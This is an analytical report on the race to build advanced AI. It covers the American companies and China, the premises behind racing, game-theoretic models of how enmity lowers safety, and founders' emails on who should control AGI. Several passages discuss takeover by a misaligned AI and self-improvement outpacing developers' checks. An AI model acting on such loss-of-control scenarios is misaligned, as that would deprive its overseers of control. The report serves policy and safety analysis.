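# Why each side in the AI race believes its own victory would be best

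## The race to advanced AI and the question of who should win it

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies, and between the United States and China, to be the first to build very capable artificial intelligence. Several of its leaders think the technology could end in catastrophe but are building it regardless. They usually say that somebody will build it anyway, and that the world will be better off if they get there first. Their rivals say the same about themselves. This report examines that belief and how far anyone should trust it when the people who hold it stand to gain so much if it is true.

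### The competitors

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. China's developers include large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, briefly had the third-ranked model in the world in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Most of the Chinese developers let anyone download their best models for free, which makes the models popular but brings in little revenue. According to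 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The two governments compete mostly through policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and calls for removing barriers to innovation, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Washington also limits which chips China can buy. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Whether Beijing is racing toward the same goal is disputed.

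As of late November 2026, the American companies are close together and the lead changes often. Google claimed first place at the end of October on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Within three weeks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first among recent models on professional work such as chip design, biology and finance, so which company leads depends partly on the test. The Chinese developers are behind, and the size of the gap also depends on the test. The best Chinese model scores 47 on the Intelligence Index and the best American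 one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at about seven months, a figure that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses as its baseline. Using a different benchmark, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 per cent in early October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

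### What they are racing toward

International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that none of the big American developers has defined what "winning" would mean. People who try to define it rely mostly on four terms.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The term is loose enough that competitors can disagree about whether anyone has already built AGI.

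Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. But the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its word for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An official who says that America leads in SI is therefore not necessarily claiming that anyone has built a superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan" for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Axios quotes both. If they are right, a company could build a superintelligence first and still gain nothing,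 because the system would not do what the company wanted.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A lead of a few months on a benchmark is much smaller, and it is uncertain whether it could grow into a decisive one.

### Whether the first to arrive would stay ahead

For most technologies, being first has not mattered much to the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives the examples of electricity and cars, which made Edison and Ford rich but soon spread to other countries. Even in weapons, a lead usually means somewhat better equipment, such as stealth bombers instead of ordinary ones. Nuclear weapons were an exception, since a country either has them or does not. People who expect AI to give someone a decisive strategic advantage think it could be another such exception.

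Their reason is self-improvement. An AI that is good enough at AI research helps to build its successor, which then does the research better and faster. If each round takes less time than the one before, a head start of a few months can grow into a gap of many generations before the second-placed developer starts the same process. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which a country six months behind finds overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. The essay is sceptical of this scenario because limits on computing power would slow the process. Self-improvement has since at least begun, though it is still far from a runaway process. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern".

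Arbel and Tokson doubt that the race has a finish line, mainly because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to take the lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation on a problem before it answers. The company kept the method quiet, but competitors could now see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. On self-improvement, Arbel and Tokson reply that performance has so far risen roughly with the logarithm of the resources used. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the resources again, and a self-improvement loop would run into limits on hardware and electricity. To win for good, they argue, a country would have to disable its rival permanently, by conquest or a credible threat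 of annihilation, which is far more than most people mean by winning the race.

The argument from leaks describes the last decade well but is less reliable as a forecast. Arbel and Tokson themselves concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Leaks can also shrink. One important channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. People familiar with Z.ai's plans told reporters in November 2026 that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. More important, no developer in this history had an AI that was rapidly improving itself, which is the only case in which the other side expects a lasting lead.

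Whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage is an open question, and the answer affects how much it matters who wins. If no such advantage exists, the "winner" is whoever happens to be ahead this year, and the choice between winners matters about as much as it does in other big industries. If one does exist, the choice could shape everything afterwards. Astral Codex Ten notes that this second case, where coming first matters most, is also the one in which the first developer is most likely to lose control of its AI, because the faster an AI improves itself, the less chance its developers have to check each version before the next one arrives.

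### The argument for racing

People who favour racing rarely write their argument out in full, but it usually comes down to three premises:

1. Someone will build this technology whether or not we do.
2. Our victory would be better than theirs.
3. Our effort makes our victory more likely.

These premises are meant to show that "we" should build advanced AI, and quickly. But racing may itself make a catastrophe more likely, so the conclusion follows only if the gain from having the better winner outweighs that added danger.

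Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, stated the first premise when he said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." There are two reasons to question it. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the belief may help make itself true, since each country treats the other's spending as evidence of a race. Chinese developers' speed also depends partly on the Americans'. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, adopt techniques that American laboratories have already proved, and buy the same training data later at a lower price. Without these advantages, the article estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. The numbers are rough, but if they are roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat.

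80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, expressing the third premise: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The same leaks weaken this premise, because some of what the leader gains by hurrying soon reaches the followers. It is also unclear when the leader could stop hurrying. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

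Everything that follows is about the second premise. People tend to argue for it less than for the other two, perhaps because it seems obvious to them. When Americans talk about China, they argue that an authoritarian government should not control the most powerful technology in history. Whatever its merits, that argument doesn't help in choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Google and Meta.

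### Why they cannot all be right

Every competitor can assert the first premise and be correct. The same goes for the third: each company's effort may well raise that company's own chances. The second premise is different. Suppose company A holds that its victory would be better for the world than B's, and B holds the reverse. At most one of them is right, and neither is if the two victories would be equally good or equally bad. If five companies each believe that their own victory would be the best of the five, at least four are mistaken. (This assumes that they all mean the same thing by "better". If each means only "better by my own values", the contradiction goes away, and so does most of the claim's interest for everybody else.)

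The essay Keep the Future Human says that "each racer is banking on being the best holder of that power." On its account, companies see themselves as responsible stewards and nations see themselves as guardians against hostile powers. The essay opposes building AGI, and it infers these motives more than it documents them. But if its description is even roughly accurate, many intelligent and well-informed people are confident of something false, and their errors all favour themselves.

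Psychologists have two standard terms for this. Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by what a person wants to be true as well as by the evidence. Self-serving bias is judging facts or fairness in a way that benefits oneself or one's side. For example, the seller of a house may think a crack in the wall is cosmetic while the buyer thinks it is structural. Each leans toward the view that would get them a better price, which is self-serving bias. They might have reached those views through motivated reasoning, if the seller stopped asking after the first builder was reassuring and the buyer went to a second one. Neither need be lying, and the seller may be right about the crack.

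Motives can be harder to identify in the AI race than in the house example. Qian argues that anxiety about losing to China leads Americans to seize on selective evidence that China is catching up. People do not normally want their fears to be true, although a company that dislikes regulation might find this fear useful.

Either kind of motive is a reason to check a claim, but does not refute it. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the US government, reported that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American leaders and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that the agency probably had a political agenda. Such an agenda could push the estimate in either direction, since a wide gap makes export controls look successful and a narrow one strengthens the case for hurrying. The eight-month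 figure was close to Epoch's average of seven. The claim that the gap was widening was less well supported, since the gap had stayed roughly constant on the independent Intelligence Index.

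## What it means to call one winner better, and by how much

People who say their own side's victory would be better can mean different things by "better," and they rarely say how much better.

### Better for us, or better for everyone

Two parents are watching their children play each other in a tennis final, and each hopes their own child will win. The parents don't disagree, and they might even agree on which child plays better. But if each says their own child is the better player, at most one of them is right.

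A claim that one side's victory in the AI race would be better can be relative, meaning better by the speaker's own values or interests, or impartial, meaning better for everyone affected, whoever is speaking. An American official and a Chinese official who each want their own country to win simply because it is theirs don't contradict each other, just as parents don't when each hopes their own child will win. The officials do contradict each other if each says that the whole world would be better off with their country in front.

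Philosophers draw a similar line between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Parfit (1984) introduced those terms in *Reasons and Persons*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* includes a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a word such as "my" or "our" that points back to the person whose reason it is. "Otherwise China would dominate us" is agent-relative because it depends on the word "us". Someone in Beijing or Nairobi could accept the agent-neutral reason "This technology should belong to a country whose people can vote their leaders out." The test sorts claims by kind but can't show whether they are true. It also leaves some cases unclear, such as wanting American values to dominate the future. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that people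 who want this either assume that those values are superior or don't care what would be good for other countries.

Competitors usually argue from what would be good for the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. But policy arguments often start from self-interest. The paper defines "AGI Racing" as the view that racing is in a country's own interest, and notes that the moral version also has to assume that this country's victory would be much better for the world. It is easy to mistake the first argument for the second. If a Chinese lead would threaten American security, Americans have a reason to want to win, but Brazilians don't share that reason until someone shows that Brazil would be worse off too.

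Preferring one's own side involves no contradiction, but it can leave both sides worse off. Parfit imagines two strangers who cannot communicate and who each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Each parent will have one surviving child if both put their own first, but three if both save the other's. Parfit thought that governments, too, ought to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens.

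Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, denied that such cases refute the ordinary view that people may favour their own. In another of Parfit's examples, each poor fisherman feeds his children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but all the children end up much worse off if nobody limits it. Adams, following the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, replied that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to agree on a limit if they can. On either view, a government can want its own country to win and still have good reason to seek an agreement with its rival.

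### What would make a winner better

Whether one winner would be better than another depends on at least four things: the winner's values, its care in avoiding accidents, its restraint in using power, and whether anyone could later take that power away.

People mostly argue about the developers' values, but a developer with admirable aims could lose control of its system through careless engineering, and its aims would then make no difference. A very careful developer could keep perfect control of its system and use it to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by a misaligned AI and misuse of an aligned one as separate catastrophic risks. The two rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one gives little reason to dismiss the other.

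Winners with the same values can also differ in how much restraint they show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that democracies with a decisive strategic advantage might largely leave other states alone, or might spread and entrench liberal democracy. The same country could sincerely defend either policy, but people elsewhere would live very differently depending on which it chose.

If others can take away the winner's power later, they have some protection against misjudging everything else. Mateusz raises the possibility that concentrating so much power in a small group would corrupt its values and erode the democracy the race was supposed to protect. If so, a company's good character today would be weak evidence of how it would behave ten years after winning.

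A competitor can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe but would use its power rather badly, so that its success is worth 0.7 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and the best outcome is 1. Company B has a 75 per cent chance, but its success would be worth 1. A's victory is then worth 0.63 and B's 0.75. If B's chance falls to 60 per cent, its victory is worth 0.60 and A comes out ahead. A is the more careful company in both cases, so being more careful does not settle whose victory would be better.

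### Better than what?

A competitor that calls its own victory better is usually comparing it with a rival's. But the competitors could also build the technology together or share its benefits, or someone could build it later, after more work on safety. A victory can be better than a rival's and still be worse than these alternatives.

Mateusz separates the claim that an American decisive advantage would be good, other things being equal, from the claim that racing is America's best bet even after rivals react to it. The United States could finish a race well ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had raced. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. A city shouldn't want a horse just because other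 cities are pulling them in, just as the fact that companies and countries are racing does not show that racing is good for them.

How a victory now compares with a later one depends mostly on what the delay would achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out the case against waiting. Aligned AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. Alignment researchers may also need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, in which case slowing AI down would slow alignment down too. They reply that people who race give up some safety for speed. If so, the same technology would be less dangerous if it were built by people who weren't hurrying, even if nobody learned much from the extra time.

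### Enmity

Game theorists have a standard way to measure how much a competitor minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that differ in capability, *c*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

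The effect of enmity is easiest to see when everyone knows everyone's capability. Say the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To catch up, the runner-up has to set its own safety at *s* − Δ, so winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back only if

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The most safety the leader can choose without falling behind is therefore its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, it can take every precaution. If the enmity is 0.8, its safety drops to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity matters in this step, so a leader that thought well of its rival would still have to reduce its safety if the rival thought badly of it.

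For two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a disaster risk, averaged over the possible leads, of about 23 per cent at an enmity of 0.25, 42 per cent at 0.5 and 67 per cent at 1. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risk is zero at 0.5 and 50 per cent at 1. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, so they aren't forecasts. The useful result is that lower enmity always lowers the risk.

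### What the size of the difference means

The rest of this discussion uses *v*, which equals 1 − *e*, for the value of a rival's win on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and one's own victory is 1. Someone with a *v* of 0.9 would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to replace a rival's certain and safe victory with their own. At 0.5 they would accept up to 50 per cent. If catastrophe means human extinction, 0.5 is an extraordinary position, because someone who holds it thinks a coin toss between extinction and their own victory is as good as the other side winning safely.

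*v* depends on how bad one thinks a catastrophe would be, as well as on one's opinion of the rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) value a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *W* and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *C* can be larger than 1. On the scale used here, that makes *v* equal to (1 − *W* + *C*)/(1 + *C*). In a winner-takes-all contest, the loser gets nothing, so *W* is 1. Then *v* is 0.5 if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad (*C* = 9). So two officials can agree entirely about China and still have very different values of *v*, because one thinks losing control of AI would be much worse than the other does.

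### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two sides each decide whether to race. If neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent and the risk to 15 per cent. If both race, each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the risk is 20 per cent. Winning means finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe then applies whichever side has won.

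When neither side races and *v* is 0.5, for example, each side can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675. The other results are:

| | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.675 | 0.855 |
| Only this side races | 0.7225 | 0.8245 |
| Only the rival races | 0.5525 | 0.7905 |
| Both race | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With *v* at 0.5, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 0.7225 rather than 0.675, and if the rival races, it yields 0.60 rather than 0.5525. Both sides therefore race and get 0.60 each, although they would each get 0.675 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to the usual argument for racing. With *v* at 0.9, each side does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither races.

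If the rival isn't racing, a side that starts to race raises its own chance of a safe victory from 0.45 to 0.595, a gain of 0.145. It also lowers the rival's chance of a safe victory from 0.45 to 0.255, a loss of 0.195. Since the side values a safe victory by the rival at *v*, racing is better for it when 0.145 is more than 0.195*v*, that is, when *v* is below about 0.74. Both changes are the same size if the rival is already racing, so the threshold is the same.

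That threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If racing alone raised a side's chance only to 55 per cent, perhaps because most of what it learned soon leaked, racing would be worthwhile only for a *v* below 0.26. If each side that raced added one percentage point of risk instead of five, racing would be worthwhile for a *v* up to about 0.95. Two people can have the same opinion of a rival and reach opposite conclusions about racing because they disagree about leaks or accidents.

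Being right about who should win helps less than one might expect. Suppose A's victory is worth 1 impartially and B's only 0.5, but B believes the reverse. The world does best if A races alone, which gives 0.7225. But B will race too, and the world gets 0.60, less than the 0.675 it would have had if both had held back. A's correct belief leads to a good result only if B stands aside, and B's mistaken belief gives it no reason to do so.

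A side's *v* can also be negative, which means the side would prefer catastrophe to a rival's victory, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out. When *v* is below −1, both sides in the example prefer a race to mutual restraint, because a catastrophe would at least stop the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Tolerating that much risk doesn't require a negative *v*, since two sides in the example accept a 20 per cent risk when *v* is 0.5.

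Agreements can change *v* without changing anybody's character. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and each side pledges half the prize to causes that both value as highly as their own victory. A rival's win is then worth half of 0.5 plus half of 1, or 0.75, which is just enough in this example to stop both sides racing. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, and control over how people live is also harder to divide than profits.

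### What the example leaves out

In the example, each side's best choice is the same whatever the rival does, but only because of the numbers chosen. In the game that Roussel and colleagues built, the best choice often depends on the rival. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and racing alone raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent. Their formulas then imply that both race if *v* is below about 0.61 and both pause if it is above about 0.90. In between, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the other races. The work is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they have a side too,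 but anyone can check the algebra.

The example also has only two sides, who choose once and at the same time. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), each additional firm makes the race riskier. Firms in that model may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. So a company's decision to race doesn't prove that it thinks its own victory would be better for the world.

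Real competitors also watch each other and react. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits the formula for the runner-up, who can catch up only by taking fewer precautions, but a laboratory game differs greatly from a company with thousands of employees. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance over time. In the model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out. Hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain, which seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance is safer. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues model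 a single decision, while a slower pace depends on a lasting agreement, which is hard to keep if neither side can see what the other is doing.

Other simplifications could push the answer either way. The risk of catastrophe in the example is the same whoever wins, so a company that claims to be more careful than its rivals is disputing that assumption as well as the value of *v*. The example also leaves out the danger that a country would start a war to stop its rival from winning, which would count against racing. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state isn't a single decision-maker. A party facing an election may gain from racing even if the country doesn't.

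The example also takes *v* as given, but in the actual race each competitor estimates how good its rival's victory would be. If the two victories would be equally good, the true *v* is 1 and racing only lowers the expected outcome, from 0.90 to 0.80. Even then, both sides would race if each undervalued the other's victory by a little more than a quarter.

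## What rival AI companies say about themselves and each other

Competitors in the AI race have often explained why a rival's victory would be bad. The fullest record comes from OpenAI, because two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, later fought in court and their private emails became evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that OpenAI published itself. Each side had reasons to pick messages that helped its case, and some passages are redacted. But most of the writers weren't addressing the public, so the emails are probably better evidence of their beliefs than a press release would be.

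### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

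Altman's email contains the first two premises of the argument for racing: someone will build AI anyway, and it would be better if a particular rival didn't build it first. But he claimed less than competitors usually do. He wrote only that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first, which taken literally could include a university, and didn't claim that he would be the best person to do it.

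In a June email to Musk, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman. Altman also described a "distributed version of the future" as the safest one. He wanted AI to be widely used, but with the hardest decisions about it left to these five people. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

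Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group. He wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and added that this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. The two aims were hard to combine, because becoming a leading institution meant hiring the best researchers away from rivals. On 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's public launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to his whole team. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that far bigger organisations outgunned them, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot."

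In less than seven months, "someone other than Google" had become "us". The change had some basis, since a non-profit that plans to share its work differs from a company that answers to shareholders. But OpenAI had only just launched, so nobody could know how its founders would behave once they had something worth controlling.

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew, and in February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no source for this philosophy, and nobody in the published emails quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, to support the charge. Ten years later Musk gave two reasons for having distrusted Google. He testified that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over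 the Trial*. He also said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about an AI that might have feelings, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Google's dominance was a reason to want almost any competitor. The story about Page, if Musk remembers it correctly, was a reason to worry about Page, but it doesn't show much about Hassabis.

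### The same fear, turned on Musk

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that a non-profit could pay for the computers they needed. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, told Musk that OpenAI had to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He wrote that with enough money OpenAI could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". According to a message from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. That July, Musk said a news report about Beijing's ambitions in AI was perhaps "another reason to change course".

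The founders then argued about who would control the new company. By Brockman's account, Musk insisted on owning 50 to 60 per cent of it. Musk proposed that he "unequivocally have initial control", which would shrink as the board grew. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the influence, which was the least he was comfortable with.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. So it was a bad idea, they told Musk, to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They said they had been careless about this until then because it had seemed hubristic to think seriously about what would happen if they succeeded.

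Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they didn't accuse him of wanting to be a dictator. He may have meant what he said, but under his proposal he could have changed his mind just when the company was about to succeed and giving up power would have been hardest. The negotiations made them doubt that he would give up control, since he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated being one. The same reasoning applies to anyone who asks for control now and promises to share it later, whatever their character.

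Brockman and Sutskever were also suspicious of Altman and of themselves. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions, a kind of bias that outsiders now suspect in every competitor.

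Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough". He told the others they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that everyone, including Musk, had agreed on a for-profit structure, and that the talks ended when the others refused him full control. The emails support most of that, but they also show that Musk himself broke off the talks and was willing, at least in that moment, for OpenAI to remain a non-profit.

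### The moral high ground

In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they had to try to remain a non-profit and work harder on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to take a "better red than dead" outlook, reversing the Cold War slogan, and to refuse to risk destroying the world in a close race. In the terms used earlier, Brockman gave a rival's safe victory a *v* well above zero. A competitor who sincerely holds this view should be willing to lose the race rather than cut its precautions.

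Brockman also wrote in the email that he believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This claim of superiority was easier to check than most, and it was wrong. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still described the problem as unsolved.

OpenAI didn't stay a pure non-profit either. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and whose non-profit parent would own anything beyond that. Altman argued that OpenAI had failed to raise enough money as a non-profit. Musk had told the founders much the same three months earlier, writing that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The need for money was real, but it justified the change only if OpenAI had to stay in the race. Brockman had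 wanted OpenAI to stay a non-profit partly to show that it deserved to win, but it gave up that status at least partly because it could not otherwise compete.

### The companies that came later

Several people who helped start or run OpenAI later founded rivals, including Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Altman made the same argument about Google in 2015.

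Amodei also talks about a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front gets others to copy its precautions. On that account, Anthropic doesn't have to win, only stay close enough to the front for rivals to take notice. But to stay there it has to release competitive models, which gives rivals a reason to hurry. Whether Anthropic makes the race safer depends on which effect is larger, whatever its intentions.

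Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. He said then that he wanted a "maximally curious" AI, which would find humanity too interesting to destroy. In August 2026, he told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, takes this second-hand from The Information and calls it nonsense. If nobody can control the AI, he asks, why does it matter who builds it first? He adds that Musk doesn't even claim to be the only person who can be trusted with AI, as rivals like Anthropic do. (Anthropic's constitution makes a more modest claim, about safety-focused developers in the plural.)

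Musk's reasoning could make sense if a developer can give an AI lasting values before losing control of it, much as parents can shape the adults their children become without being able to control them. It would then matter a great deal who the developer was. Musk's remark about curiosity suggests that he has something like this in mind. But he would still need to show that his company is better than the others at instilling good values, and wanting to be first is no evidence of that. Landymore thinks the behaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot, is evidence against it.

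Musk mocked Anthropic in November 2026 because it might create the superintelligence it fears, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Anthropic was then agreeing to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Someone who thought an Anthropic victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would presumably hesitate to sell it that power. Musk might answer that Anthropic would otherwise buy it elsewhere and that the money helps his own side, but the sale still suggests that he fears Anthropic less than he once feared DeepMind.

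Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two others that June. The founders announced that a safe superintelligence would be their only product, so that short-term commercial pressure couldn't interfere with safety. They didn't name a rival, but Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and the promise to avoid product cycles was fairly clearly a response to what happened there.

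Meta's case is different because its head, Mark Zuckerberg, has complained mainly about who would direct superintelligence and given much less attention to anyone losing control of it. By 2016, according to a New York Times reporter, he had called fears about AI "hysterical" and thought disease and violence were likelier disasters. In a letter of July 2025, he wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, while others in the industry, whom he didn't name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and have people live on what it produced.

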